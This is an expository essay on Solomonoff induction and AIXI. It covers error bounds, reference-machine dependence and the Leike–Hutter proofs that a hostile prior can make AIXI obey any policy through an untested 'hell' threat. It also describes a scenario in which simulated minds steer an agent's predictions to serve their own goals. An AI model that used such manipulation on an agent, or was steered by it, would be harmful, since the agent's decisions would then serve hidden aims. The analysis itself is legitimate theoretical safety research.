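# How broad a rational agent's prior should be: the Solomonoff distribution and the problem of imaginary imperatives

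## What a prior is and how an agent acts on one

In Bayesian decision theory, a prior is the set of weights an agent gives to possible worlds before it has any evidence. The agent revises those weights as observations come in, and it picks the action with the highest expected value under its current weights. A prior can be narrow, with all its weight on a handful of hypotheses, or broad. One of the broadest is the Solomonoff distribution, which goes back to a 1964 paper by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and gives some weight to every world a computer program could generate.

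A broad prior is appealing because an agent can learn only what its prior allows for. But a prior that includes every computable world includes some very strange ones, such as worlds where the agent is punished for ever because it once turned left, worlds where small favours earn absurdly large rewards, and worlds whose inhabitants would like to influence what the agent believes. If the agent maximises expected value, such a world can change the agent's actions even if it doesn't exist, because the prior gives it weight. So the question of how broad a rational agent's prior should be is partly about learning and partly about how to handle the hypotheses that the prior includes.

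### How evidence moves the weights

Suppose the agent's hypotheses are H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, with prior weights w(H) that sum to one. Each hypothesis gives a probability to any sequence of observations x. That probability, P(x | H), is the *likelihood* of H. The agent's own probability for x, before it has seen anything, is the average of the likelihoods, each counted by its weight:

P(x) = Σ w(H) · P(x | H)

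This average is the *mixture*, and it is what the agent predicts with. Once x has actually come in, Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis its new weight:

w(H | x) = w(H) · P(x | H) / P(x)

A hypothesis therefore gains or loses probability depending on whether it gave the observations a higher or lower probability than the mixture did. The update is easier to do in one's head when comparing two hypotheses, because the denominator cancels and the new odds between them are the old odds times the ratio of their likelihoods.

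The old weight is a factor on the right-hand side, so if it is zero, the new weight is also zero, whatever the likelihood. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call this the zero-prior problem. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that giving a hypothesis zero weight means treating it as refuted from the beginning, and that no later evidence can raise its weight, which is bad if the hypothesis is true.

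For example, an agent watching a device that prints 0s and 1s might assume it is a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and spread its weight evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. If θ is the chance of a 1, a particular sequence with s ones and f zeros has probability θ^s · (1 − θ)^f. The average of this probability over all θ is s! · f! / (n + 1)!, where n = s + f is the number of symbols so far. This gives Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

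Now suppose the device prints 010101 and keeps alternating. After ten symbols, five of each kind, the agent puts the chance of a 1 at 6/12. After twenty it puts it at 11/22, and after a million it is still at one half. After an odd number of symbols, the agent does slightly worse than a blind guess. For example, after five 0s and four 1s it gives the next 1 a probability of 5/11, about 45%, and the next symbol is a 1. As the symbols accumulate, the agent's weight concentrates around θ = ½, so it learns that the coin is fair. It never learns the alternation, because no hypothesis in its prior depends on the order of the symbols.

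Suppose instead that the agent had put one thousandth of its weight on the hypothesis "alternates, starting with 0" and the rest on the coins. The alternating hypothesis gives the observed sequence probability 1 at every length. The coins, taken together, give the first ten symbols a probability of 5! · 5!/11!, or 1/2,772. The odds in favor of alternation therefore rise from 1 to 999 to 2,772 to 999, which raises its weight to about 73%. After twenty symbols, the odds are about 3,900 to 1.

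| Symbols seen | Probability of the sequence if the device is a coin | Weight on "alternates" | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 4 | 1/30 | 2.9% | 51.5% |
| 8 | 1/630 | 38.7% | 69.3% |
| 10 | 1/2,772 | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| 20 | 1/3,879,876 | 99.97% | 99.99% |

If the reserved weight is zero, the agent never learns, but above zero its exact size matters less than one might expect. Had it been one millionth, the agent would have reached odds of about 4 to 1 after twenty symbols, so a weight a thousand times smaller delays learning by roughly ten symbols. Bounds of this kind, in general form, are much of the argument for a broad prior.

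For an actual coin, one thousandth looks like a generous weight for alternation. Arbital's dialogue *Solomonoff induction* argues that it looks generous because we already know about coins and barrels. For a mind whose first two observations ever are a 1 and a 0, the hypothesis that the universe consists of alternating bits is no less reasonable than the hypothesis that it produces bits at some unknown random frequency.

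The zero-prior problem also arises within the class of coins, because an even spread over all values of θ gives every interval some weight but each single value none. Rathmanner and Hutter apply this to ravens. Let θ be the share of ravens that are black. After seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, an agent with the even spread gives a probability of 1,001/1,011, or about 99%, to the next ten being black too. Yet its weight on θ = 1 stays at zero even after a million black ravens, so it remains certain that not all ravens are black. A direct fix is to put half the prior weight on θ = 1 and spread the rest evenly. The weight on "all ravens are black" then rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n black ravens, which is about 99% after a hundred.

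"No ravens are black" seems to deserve positive weight as much as that point does, and so does "exactly half of ravens are black". One can patch the prior by hand, adding weight to a point here and an alternating sequence there, but each patch only helps against the surprise that prompted it. Rathmanner and Hutter want a single rule that gives positive weight to every hypothesis anyone could reasonably hold. Such a rule can cover only a countable collection of hypotheses, meaning one that can be put into a list, because positive weights over any larger collection can't sum to one. The real numbers between 0 and 1 can't be listed, but computer programs can, since each is a finite string of bits.

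### Programs as hypotheses

A function is *computable* if some fixed procedure yields its value for any input after finitely many steps. In 1936 Alan Turing made "fixed procedure" precise with what is now called the Turing machine, which has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. A *universal* Turing machine can do whatever any other Turing machine would do when given a program describing that machine. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be universal. The theory fixes one universal machine, the *reference machine* U, and measures the length of every hypothesis in U's language.

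The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a thousand 9s has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it, while a typical string of a thousand random digits has high complexity because no program for it is much shorter than the string itself. The measure depends on the reference machine, but this dependence is bounded. If a program c bits long on machine A can interpret machine B's language, then no object's complexity on A exceeds its complexity on B by more than c bits. People disagree about how reassuring this bound is, since nothing in the definition keeps c small.

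With a reference machine in hand, Solomonoff's distribution takes one line. The probability that the observations begin with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output on U begins with x. Only *minimal* programs count, those that would no longer produce x if one cut any bits off the end. Some restriction of the sort is necessary. Arbital's sceptic notices that if "0", "1" and "01" all counted as programs, the three would already weigh ½ + ½ + ¼, which is more than one.

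Rathmanner and Hutter derive the weight 2^(−length(p)) from indifference. Suppose the world runs on some program of at most L bits and the agent has no view about which. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so each gets a weight of 2^(−L). A shorter program p can be padded to L bits with any string and will still do the same thing. There are 2^(L − length(p)) ways to pad it, so the padded copies together weigh 2^(L − length(p)) · 2^(−L) = 2^(−length(p)). This doesn't depend on L, so L can grow without limit. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that the reference machine prints something that begins with x when its input is a sequence of fair coin flips. Indifference over long strings thus produces a preference for simple hypotheses, which Rathmanner and Hutter present as a justification of Occam's razor. However, the indifference is over strings as one particular machine reads them, so the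 argument already assumes a choice of machine.

There is a second way to write the same thing, closer to the coin example. Let ν range over probabilistic hypotheses that programs can specify, and give each a weight by its own complexity:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

This is the mixture from before, but nobody has to choose its weights one by one. M sums over programs that each print one definite sequence, while ξ averages hypotheses that may involve chance, yet the two agree up to a constant factor. Rathmanner and Hutter explain why with an example of two doors, one hiding a cat and the other a dog. Each possible arrangement is definite, but someone who gives 60% to the first arrangement will treat what is behind the first door as a matter of chance. Mixtures of definite worlds can imitate chance in this way, so M loses nothing by leaving out hypotheses that involve it.

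Strictly speaking, the hypotheses in this mixture are *semimeasures*. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution over sequences, except that the probabilities of the continuations of a sequence x may add up to less than the probability of x. The shortfall is the chance that the program prints x and then nothing more.

The agent predicts that the symbol a will come after x with probability M(xa)/M(x). In the coin example, the weight of one thousandth on alternation is about what a ten-bit program would have, since 2^(−10) is 1/1,024. Laplace's rule is also a program in the sum, and the agent weighs the two against each other as before, except that their starting odds now depend on the difference in their lengths. Nobody can carry out the full calculation, because the sum has infinitely many terms and there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will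 eventually print x. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that approach M(x) from below, but one never knows how far off they are. The distribution serves as an ideal for judging methods that people can use. It is the standard example of a *universal prior*, which is any prior with positive weight on every world in this broad computable class.

Any prior over infinitely many hypotheses, however broad, must give most of them very little weight. At most a hundred hypotheses can have a weight of 1% or more, at most a million can have a weight of one millionth or more, and so on. Arbital's enthusiast offers this as an argument for Occam's razor. The sceptic correctly replies that the argument works for any way of ranking hypotheses by complexity, so it doesn't single out program length, the measure that the Solomonoff distribution uses.

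### From prediction to action

So far the agent has only observed. Leike sets out the general case, in which the agent also acts. At each time step the agent takes an action and then receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations might be camera images, and the reward might come from a human supervisor. The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. A *world*, or environment, is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to each possible percept, given any history and next action. It takes the agent's actions as input and does not predict them.

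If rewards keep arriving forever, their sum can be infinite, which would make policies impossible to compare. The usual solution is *discounting*, which multiplies the reward at step t by a factor γₜ, where the factors have a finite sum. With the common choice γₜ = 0.99^t, all but 1% of the total weight falls within the next 459 steps, so the agent effectively has a finite horizon. Leike also assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Any bounded rewards can be rescaled to fit this range, but the assumption rules out worlds with unlimited stakes, and some of the later problems come from agents whose values have no upper limit.

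The *expected value* of a policy π in a world ν is the average discounted reward that an agent would collect there if it followed π:

V(π, ν) = expected value of Σ γₜ · rₜ, when π acts in ν

An agent that does not know which world it inhabits can average once more, over worlds. AIXI, the idealised agent that Marcus Hutter developed, does so with the universal weights. It follows the policy π for which

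Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

is largest. As experience accumulates, Bayes' rule replaces the weights 2^(−K(ν)) with updated ones, and AIXI acts on those. Arbital has the short version: AIXI takes its beliefs from Solomonoff induction and its decisions from expected reward. Like M itself, it is beyond the reach of any actual computer.

Every term in the sum has two factors, so a world can influence the decision by being probable or by making the outcome depend heavily on what the agent does. Rathmanner and Hutter give a medical example in which a test leaves a patient with a 10% chance of cancer. Treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 0.01, and missing a cancer carries a loss of 1. Treatment then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and no treatment has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The doctor should treat, which is uncontroversial even though the patient is probably healthy. Treatment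 would still have the lower expected loss if cancer were less probable but missing it were enough worse.

A predictor can also test every hypothesis against every symbol without risk, whereas an agent gets evidence only about the actions it takes. Suppose two worlds produce exactly the same percepts as long as the agent keeps to the left-hand path, but differ completely on the right. While the agent stays left, the ratio of their likelihoods is 1 at every step, so the odds between them stay where the prior set them. To find out which world it is in, the agent would have to go right, and that could be a *trap*, an action whose bad consequences nothing can undo. The prior's influence on predictions fades over time, but its influence on actions need not. Leike shows that with an unlucky or hostile choice of prior, AIXI can misbehave drastically.

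### Demands from worlds that do not exist

The literature has no settled name for this problem. This report uses *imaginary imperative* to mean a demand on the agent's action that comes only from a world that is in the agent's prior but does not exist.

People sometimes follow imaginary imperatives. A man taps the door-frame twice before he leaves the house, as he has since he was a boy, because something terrible might happen if he didn't. Nobody told him to, and if pressed, he would say he doesn't believe it. He taps only because he hasn't quite ruled it out. Tapping takes no effort, the terrible thing would be very bad, and he has never left the house without tapping, so he has no evidence about what would happen if he did.

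Fire insurance differs from the door-frame case, even for someone whose house never burns down, because houses burn at a measurable rate and the premium is based on that rate. There is no such rate for the door-frame. The terrible world's weight comes entirely from the prior, and it remains only because no evidence has borne on it. An outsider who knows which world is real can immediately tell the two cases apart, but the agent has only its weights, and to the agent an imaginary imperative is one more term in the sum. Advising the agent to "just ignore the silly ones" therefore doesn't work, because the agent would need a test for silliness, and the prior was supposed to be that test.

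Imaginary imperatives come in three main forms. In an *untested threat*, a world punishes the agent severely if it ever breaks some rule (in the extreme case, with a hell environment, where reward is zero forever). The agent obeys, so it never learns whether the threat was real. In a *tiny chance of a vast stake*, a world has almost no weight but would bring so much reward or harm that its term outweighs all the others in the sum. In a world *whose inhabitants steer predictions*, a simple program produces minds that work out who might be using the Solomonoff distribution. They make their world's output match that user's observations up to a chosen moment, then skew the forecast to serve their own goals.

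## The case for a prior that excludes no computable world

Giving the strange worlds zero weight would eliminate the imaginary imperatives. Defenders of universal induction, among them Ray Solomonoff, Marcus Hutter and Samuel Rathmanner, have a strong reason to keep those worlds anyway. They can prove that a predictor with a universal prior makes only a limited number of avoidable mistakes, whichever computable world it is in, but the proof covers only the worlds that the prior includes.

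### How dominance limits errors

The proof rests on one inequality. The mixture ξ is a sum of terms, one for each world, and none of them is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. If μ is the true world and w(μ) is its prior weight, then for every sequence of observations x

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x)

This property is called *dominance*. In the coin example, an agent that gives alternation a weight of one thousandth assigns every alternating sequence, however long, a probability of at least one thousandth. The Solomonoff distribution has the same property. If a program L bits long prints the true sequence, it adds at least 2^(−L) to M(x) for every x that the sequence begins with. For worlds that involve chance, the bound is M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), up to a constant factor.

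Suppose a 100-bit program produces the observations. One can think of M(x) as the total weight of the programs that still fit what the agent has seen. This total is at most 1 at the start, and it can't fall below 2^(−100), because the true program always fits. Whenever the true next symbol has a probability of one half or less, the programs that don't print it hold at least half of the remaining weight. They all drop out, so the total at least halves. This can happen at most 100 times, even in an infinite sequence, because a hundred halvings bring the total from 1 down to 2^(−100). Leike uses this argument to bound the number of wrong guesses. An agent that always guesses the most probable symbol can be wrong only at these steps, so it makes at most 100 errors, even though there are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits.

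One can also add up the probability that the agent gives to wrong symbols. Let pₜ be the probability of the true symbol at step t. The product of all the pₜ is at least M(x), so it is never less than 2^(−100). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

Σ −ln pₜ ≤ 100 · ln 2 ≈ 69.3

Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p, the sum of all the 1 − pₜ is also at most 69.3. For a sequence of complexity K, the limit is K ln 2. If the agent gave the true symbol a probability of 50% at a hundred steps and was certain of it at every other step, the sum would be only 50. The sum gets closer to the limit when the agent is slightly unsure at many steps. For example, a thousand steps at which the true symbol has a probability of 93.3% add up to 67, and the agent guesses correctly at all of them.

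If the world involves chance, even someone who knows μ will keep making wrong guesses, so the fair test is how far M's probabilities are from μ's. By dominance, ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The expected value of this logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between μ and M, and it is a sum with one term for each time step. Each term is at least as large as the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities at that step. This gives the bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978:

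Σ E[(M(xₜ | past) − μ(xₜ | past))²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + constant

Here E is the expected value under μ, and the squares are summed over the possible next symbols and over time. Suppose K(μ) is 100, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the constant is small enough to ignore. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the sum, so the bound implies that the expected number of forecasts at least that far off is under 3,500, however long the sequence runs.

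Leike also bounds the number of extra wrong guesses. If someone who knew μ would expect to guess wrong a million times, the agent can expect at most about 23,700 more errors, an increase of 2.4%. This worst case requires a world whose probabilities come very close to one half, so that the likelier outcome is only slightly more likely than the other. If the probabilities always stay at least 0.1 away from one half, the agent can expect at most 693 extra errors, no matter how long it keeps guessing.

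### A different reference machine

These numbers depend on the reference machine, because K does. The *invariance theorem* limits that dependence, and the limit carries over to the errors. If machine A can interpret machine B's language with a c-bit program, moving from B to A adds at most c ln 2 to the error bound. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) states the same relation for the distributions themselves, with the Solomonoff distribution of any universal machine dominating that of every other. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, the agent that made at most 100 errors now makes at most 1,100, which is a lot worse, but it still eventually learns the sequence.

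However, Leike points out that c can be so large that no guarantee for a finite time holds on all machines. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any string, however complicated, one can design a universal machine on which its complexity is one bit. They regard such machines as pathological and assume that short interpreters exist between any two *natural* ones, but admit that "natural" has no rigorous definition. Defining a natural machine as one with a short interpreter on some agreed machine would be circular, because one would have to pick the agreed machine for being natural.

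The problem is most serious when there is little data. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any short record and any finite continuation, some universal machine will predict exactly that continuation. They propose putting everything one already knows, in the extreme all of science, before the new observations, so that the record is never short. This works well where the older knowledge bears on the new question, but helps less elsewhere. It also relies on the distributions of different machines converging as data accumulate, and the philosopher Sven Neth has argued that computable approximations to those distributions need not converge.

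### What it costs to leave a world out

The general error bound is ln(1/w(μ)), where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world μ. The bound grows without limit as this weight approaches zero, and a weight of zero gives no guarantee.

Including a world that turns out to be false does very little harm by comparison. Suppose a physicist trusts a narrow prior over a few dozen theories. She could keep half her weight on that prior and give the other half to the Solomonoff distribution. This halves the weight of each of her theories, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the error bound for each. For a deterministic sequence, this means at most one more wrong guess. She also gains a finite bound for every other computable world, where she previously had none. For prediction, this is the best argument for breadth, and it holds whether or not the extra worlds are strange.

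With a universal prior, the agent also doesn't have to invent weights later on. Scientists often think of a theory only after they have seen the data it is meant to explain, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much prior weight such a theory should get. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that every computable theory has had its weight, 2^(−K), from the start. A theory made up to fit the data by simply listing the observations is at least as complex as they are, so its weight is tiny. They see the same preference for simplicity in astronomy, where the geocentric model needed more and more epicycles to match the planets and was eventually replaced by Copernicus's simpler one.

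Sunehag and Hutter derive the Solomonoff distribution from four demands on an agent's behavior, without mentioning errors. The agent must give its prediction as a program. It must accept and reject bets consistently, which forces it to act as though it had probabilities. Before it has any evidence, its choice between programs may depend only on their lengths and on what is at stake. It may not change its choice of program after observing something the program had already predicted. Together these demands determine both the prior and Bayesian updating. Dropping any of them leaves part of the method undetermined.

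The third demand still depends on how one writes down the hypotheses, as their example shows. In it, a box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code first separates fruit from vegetables and then one fruit from the other, indifference at each step gives the carrot a probability of one half. If each item has its own symbol, the carrot gets one third.

The derivation also assumes that a program on the reference machine produces the observations. This is a form of *realisability*, the assumption that the true world has some weight in the prior. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a *grain of truth*. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that without realisability, the agent's weights may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may all be wrong.

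A simple example reproduces the swinging. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent believes it lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time and gives each hypothesis half its weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three, so when heads lead by seven, the odds are 2,187 to 1. The lead of heads over tails is a random walk, so it will reach seven in each direction infinitely often. The agent will therefore keep switching between being more than 99.9% sure of 75% and more than 99.9% sure of 25%. More data won't help, because the agent gives no weight to the coin being fair.

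Part of the guarantee still holds when the world isn't computable. Demski and Garrabrant suggest treating the hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the agent's total loss exceeds that of any expert h by at most ln(1/w(h)), where w(h) is the agent's initial trust in h. An agent that uses M therefore predicts almost as well as any computable method would. Leike gives the example of a coin whose bias is an incomputable number. M gives no weight to that exact bias but some to every nearby fraction, and its forecasts of the next toss still become accurate, apart from a share of tosses that shrinks to zero. So for pure prediction, the prior's defenders need to assume only that some computable method would do well.

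### A learner that does not fit in its own class

The class of computable worlds is broad, but it leaves out some worlds that an agent might care about, including worlds that contain agents like itself. For any computable predictor, there is a device that runs the same predictor and always prints the symbol to which it assigns a lower probability. The device is also computable, and the predictor does badly on it at every step. So no computable predictor can learn all computable sequences. M can, so M isn't computable, and neither is AIXI. A world whose percepts depend on what another AIXI does is in general not computable, so AIXI's prior excludes it.

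Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to make it wrong. The same problem is common in games, because each player is trying to predict others who are trying to predict him. If two players predict each other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes.

The best-known solution is the *reflective oracle*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, such as what a given program will eventually do. A reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that consult the oracle itself, and it answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Leike used this construction to define a large class of worlds in which agents can have a grain of truth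 about one another.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025) extends the idea to hypotheses that describe whole universes, including the agent itself, whereas AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as input. The embedded agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and it learns about itself from what it does. Its prior covers all computable universes and favors those with short descriptions. Using reflective oracles, Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents do have a grain of truth, so several of them can form consistent predictions of one another.

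This also changes how the agents act. Two similar agents take fewer bits to describe together than two different ones, so the prior gives more weight to universes in which others resemble the agent. The agent's own choice is then evidence about what the others will choose. Such an agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, because it expects the copy to do the same.

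This closes the gap in theory, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent with a reflective oracle still needs unlimited computing power. It also makes the prior even broader than Solomonoff's. The prior still includes every computable world that punishes left turns or gives absurd rewards.

### When the errors come, and whether there is a free lunch

The bound limits how many errors the agent makes without fixing when it makes them. An agent could predict perfectly for a million steps and then use up most of its allowance. Rathmanner and Hutter give a more useful bound for an agent that has already seen n symbols. The future error is at most

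(K(μ | x) + K(n)) · ln 2 + constant

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest description of the world for someone who already has the record x. They imagine a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of a million bits. Beforehand, the bound on errors is of the order of a million. After the image has appeared once, "print that again" is a complete description of the rest, and hardly any errors remain. But if the future is going to be very different from the past, the record is of little use and the bound stays high.

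The agent never entirely rules out such a change. After n ones in a row, the probability that M gives to a zero is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, because "print ones until step n, then a zero" is a short program whenever n is easy to describe. Oddly, this makes a zero more probable after a million ones than after 982,093. These probabilities are very small, and their sum over the whole sequence is finite, so they hardly matter for a predictor. But worlds that match the familiar one up to some chosen moment and then depart from it keep some weight after any amount of evidence. Leike adds that the probability M gives to a zero shrinks more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero.

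A more general objection comes from the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over all possible data. Among all sequences of 1,000 bits, for example, any given beginning is followed by a 0 exactly as often as by a 1. If every sequence is equally likely, the earlier bits therefore don't help predict the next one, and every method is right half the time on average.

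This is consistent with the error bound. Fewer than 2^900 programs are shorter than 900 bits, so at most one in 2^100 of these sequences has such a program. An even average over all sequences is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. For a typical sequence, K is about 1,000, so the bound allows about 1,000 errors in 1,000 guesses and rules out almost nothing. The theorems show that a method must favor some sequences over others to succeed, but not that favoring simple ones fails in a world that has a short description.

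Rathmanner and Hutter find it absurd to treat structured and random worlds as equally likely, since we find patterns wherever we look and everyone relies on them. Their view is sensible, but it rests on past experience, and David Hume objected that justifying induction by past experience already assumes that induction works. The theorem is weaker and avoids this circularity. It shows only that if the world has a short description, the agent will soon predict it well.

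### What carries over to an agent that acts

Solomonoff called his distribution a kind of gold standard, and Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess, which one could play by searching every line to the end of the game. No computer can do that, yet chess programs got strong by approximating it. Recent work still treats AIXI as an ideal of this kind. Meulemans and colleagues start from it and hope that their own agents will become a gold standard for settings with several learners. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence. Hutter co-wrote both papers, so they are better evidence that the research program is active than that the rest of the field has accepted it.

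For an agent that acts, the guarantees are much weaker. If the agent follows a policy π in a world μ, the two together determine the probability of each sequence of percepts. Dominance also applies to these sequences, so the agent's forecasts of what will happen under π become accurate. Since the rewards are bounded and discounted, its estimate of how much reward π will bring becomes accurate too. This is *on-policy* convergence: the agent learns the value of the policy it actually follows.

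No such result holds for other policies. The bound covers squared errors averaged over the histories that the agent's own actions produce, so a path it never takes, like the right-hand path in the earlier example, adds nothing to the average. The agent's estimate for such a path may be wrong by any amount the range of rewards allows.

The results on the quality of AIXI's actions are weak. Demski and Garrabrant observe that AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward if the world is a random draw from the Solomonoff distribution, but this is little more than AIXI's definition. They know of no optimality result for its actions that doesn't assume realisability, whereas the bound on predictive loss holds without that assumption. The invariance theorem is no reassurance here either, because changing the reference machine can permanently change what AIXI does.

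## Threats that the agent never tests because it obeys them

AIXI's dependence on the reference machine is about as bad as it could be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects a little reward from doing so. They call their results entirely negative.

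The proof uses a *hell environment*, the extreme form of an untested threat, where a single forbidden action brings zero reward forever.

### A copy of the world with a punishment attached

Given any universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, Leike and Hutter construct a world ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces each percept with the same probability as ξ. Once the agent deviates from π, ν gives zero reward at every step from then on, whatever the agent does.

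This world is already in the prior. The broad class contains every world whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. That includes ξ itself, and because π is computable, a program can also check the agent's actions against it and switch to zeros when one of them differs. So every universal prior gives ν some weight. A *dogmatic prior* gives it much more:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Here ε is a small positive number, say 0.01. The new prior is still universal because every world in ξ keeps 0.5% of its old weight, which is still positive. The two weights add up to less than one, which the theory allows. Only the odds between them affect the agent's choices, and these are 100 to 1 in favor of the threat.

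Now suppose the agent follows π. Whatever it observes, ν and ξ gave that observation the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't move. After any obedient history, the weights are

threat (ν): 1/(1 + ε) ≈ 0.990

no threat (ξ): ε/(1 + ε) ≈ 0.0099

A million obedient steps leave both numbers unchanged, because the hypotheses differ only in what they predict would happen if the agent disobeyed. In the coin example, twenty symbols were enough to overturn odds of 999 to 1 because the hypotheses made different predictions about what the agent would see. One disobedient step followed by any positive reward would refute the threat, since ν assigns such a reward a probability of zero.

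### Why obeying is the only optimal action

Value here is a share of the highest reward still attainable, so 1 means full reward at every remaining step and 0 means none. By the theorem, if the value under ξ of continuing with π after an obedient history is greater than ε, the action that π prescribes next is the only optimal one under ξ′.

If the agent obeys and goes on following π, it can expect r from ξ. It can also expect r from ν, which copies ξ along this path. The average is

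1/(1 + ε) · r + ε/(1 + ε) · r = r

which is greater than ε by assumption. If the agent takes any other action, ν pays nothing, and ξ pays at most 1. Disobeying is therefore worth at most

1/(1 + ε) · 0 + ε/(1 + ε) · 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. So obeying is better, and the same comparison applies at the next step, and at every later step for as long as r stays above ε.

With ε = 0.01, disobeying is worth at most 0.0099. An agent that expects only 0.02 from obeying, a fiftieth of the maximum, still obeys, even if it is certain that disobeying would bring the full reward at every step without the threat. The agent disobeys only if it expects less than about 1% of the maximum reward from following π, so someone who tried to break the habit by withholding rewards would have to convince it that its future rewards will be that low. If ε were one millionth, even a very rare accidental reward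 could keep it obedient.

Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Let π be a policy that gets only every third bit right. It earns 1/3 on average, well above ε, so with the matching dogmatic prior AIXI follows π and gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half right. Worse, AIXI's forecasts along π become accurate, so it keeps making wrong guesses even after it has learned to predict that they will fail.

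However, an agent that looks only one step ahead does succeed at this task. When it expects the prescribed guess to be wrong, obeying earns it nothing at that step. It doesn't care about later steps, so the threat doesn't affect its choice.

The theorem has a stronger consequence for an agent that discounts the future. If k is large enough, the first k steps carry nearly all of the discounted reward. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many histories of that length, and π has some positive value after each of them. If ε is below the smallest of these values, the agent obeys for all k steps. A large enough k therefore makes the difference between its total reward and π's as small as one likes, in every world, computable or not. If the agent has a finite lifetime, after which rewards no longer count, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which it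 is the only optimal one.

The construction also works for Bayesian agents with narrower priors. In a later version of the proof, Leike gives each world a threatening twin and moves a share 1 − ε of the world's weight to it. While the agent obeys, it can't tell a world from its twin. This version doesn't need ξ to be one of the worlds in the class, so the class can be much smaller, as long as it contains the twins.

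### How much weight a threat needs

The dogmatic prior gives the threat 99% of the weight. More generally, suppose that a threat has weight q, that obeying yields r whether or not the threat is real, and that disobeying yields s if there is no threat and nothing if there is. Obeying is then worth r and disobeying is worth (1 − q) · s, so the agent obeys when

r > (1 − q) · s

In other words, q has to be greater than 1 − r/s.

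| Value of obeying (r) | Value of disobeying if there is no threat (s) | Weight above which the threat works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 98% |

With bounded rewards, a small q therefore changes the agent's choice only when r is slightly less than s, between (1 − q) · s and s. By obeying, the agent then gives up s − r, which is less than q · s and so less than q, because s is at most 1. By the agent's own estimate, it loses at most a millionth of the attainable reward by obeying a threat with a weight of one millionth. This bound would not hold if punishments could be arbitrarily large.

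To estimate q roughly under a less contrived prior, suppose that adding the rule "after any departure from π, give no reward" to a world's program takes 30 extra bits. The version with the threat then starts with 2^(−30), or about a billionth, of the original's weight. As long as the agent obeys, both versions predict the same observations, so this ratio never changes. Other worlds may punish the same action, and their weights add up, but the agent gives up much reward only if the total is a sizable fraction of one.

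There are also worlds that punish obedience. If their weight is q′, obeying is worth (1 − q′) · r, and when q′ equals q, the two kinds of threat cancel. This balance doesn't last, because each time the agent obeys unharmed, it rules out worlds that would have punished it for obeying, but none that punish disobedience. The man who has always tapped the door-frame has ruled out every world where tapping is immediately fatal, but he has never tested whether not tapping is. If the weights were small to begin with, his two options are still worth nearly the same, which may be why we find the habit odd but harmless.

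### A prior under which no action matters

Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, under which all policies are equally good for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. A new reference machine treats the first m bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each step. At each step, the machine flips the agent's action if the key's bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0. It then runs the rest of the program on the old machine, which receives the resulting action.

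All keys are equally likely under the resulting prior, so the altered action is a fair coin flip whatever the agent does. The agent can't learn how its next action will be altered, because each bit of the key applies to only one step. Every policy therefore has the same expected value, so AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

The indifference prior is more fragile than the dogmatic one. It needs a machine with no programs of m bits or fewer, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime increases but the machine stays the same.

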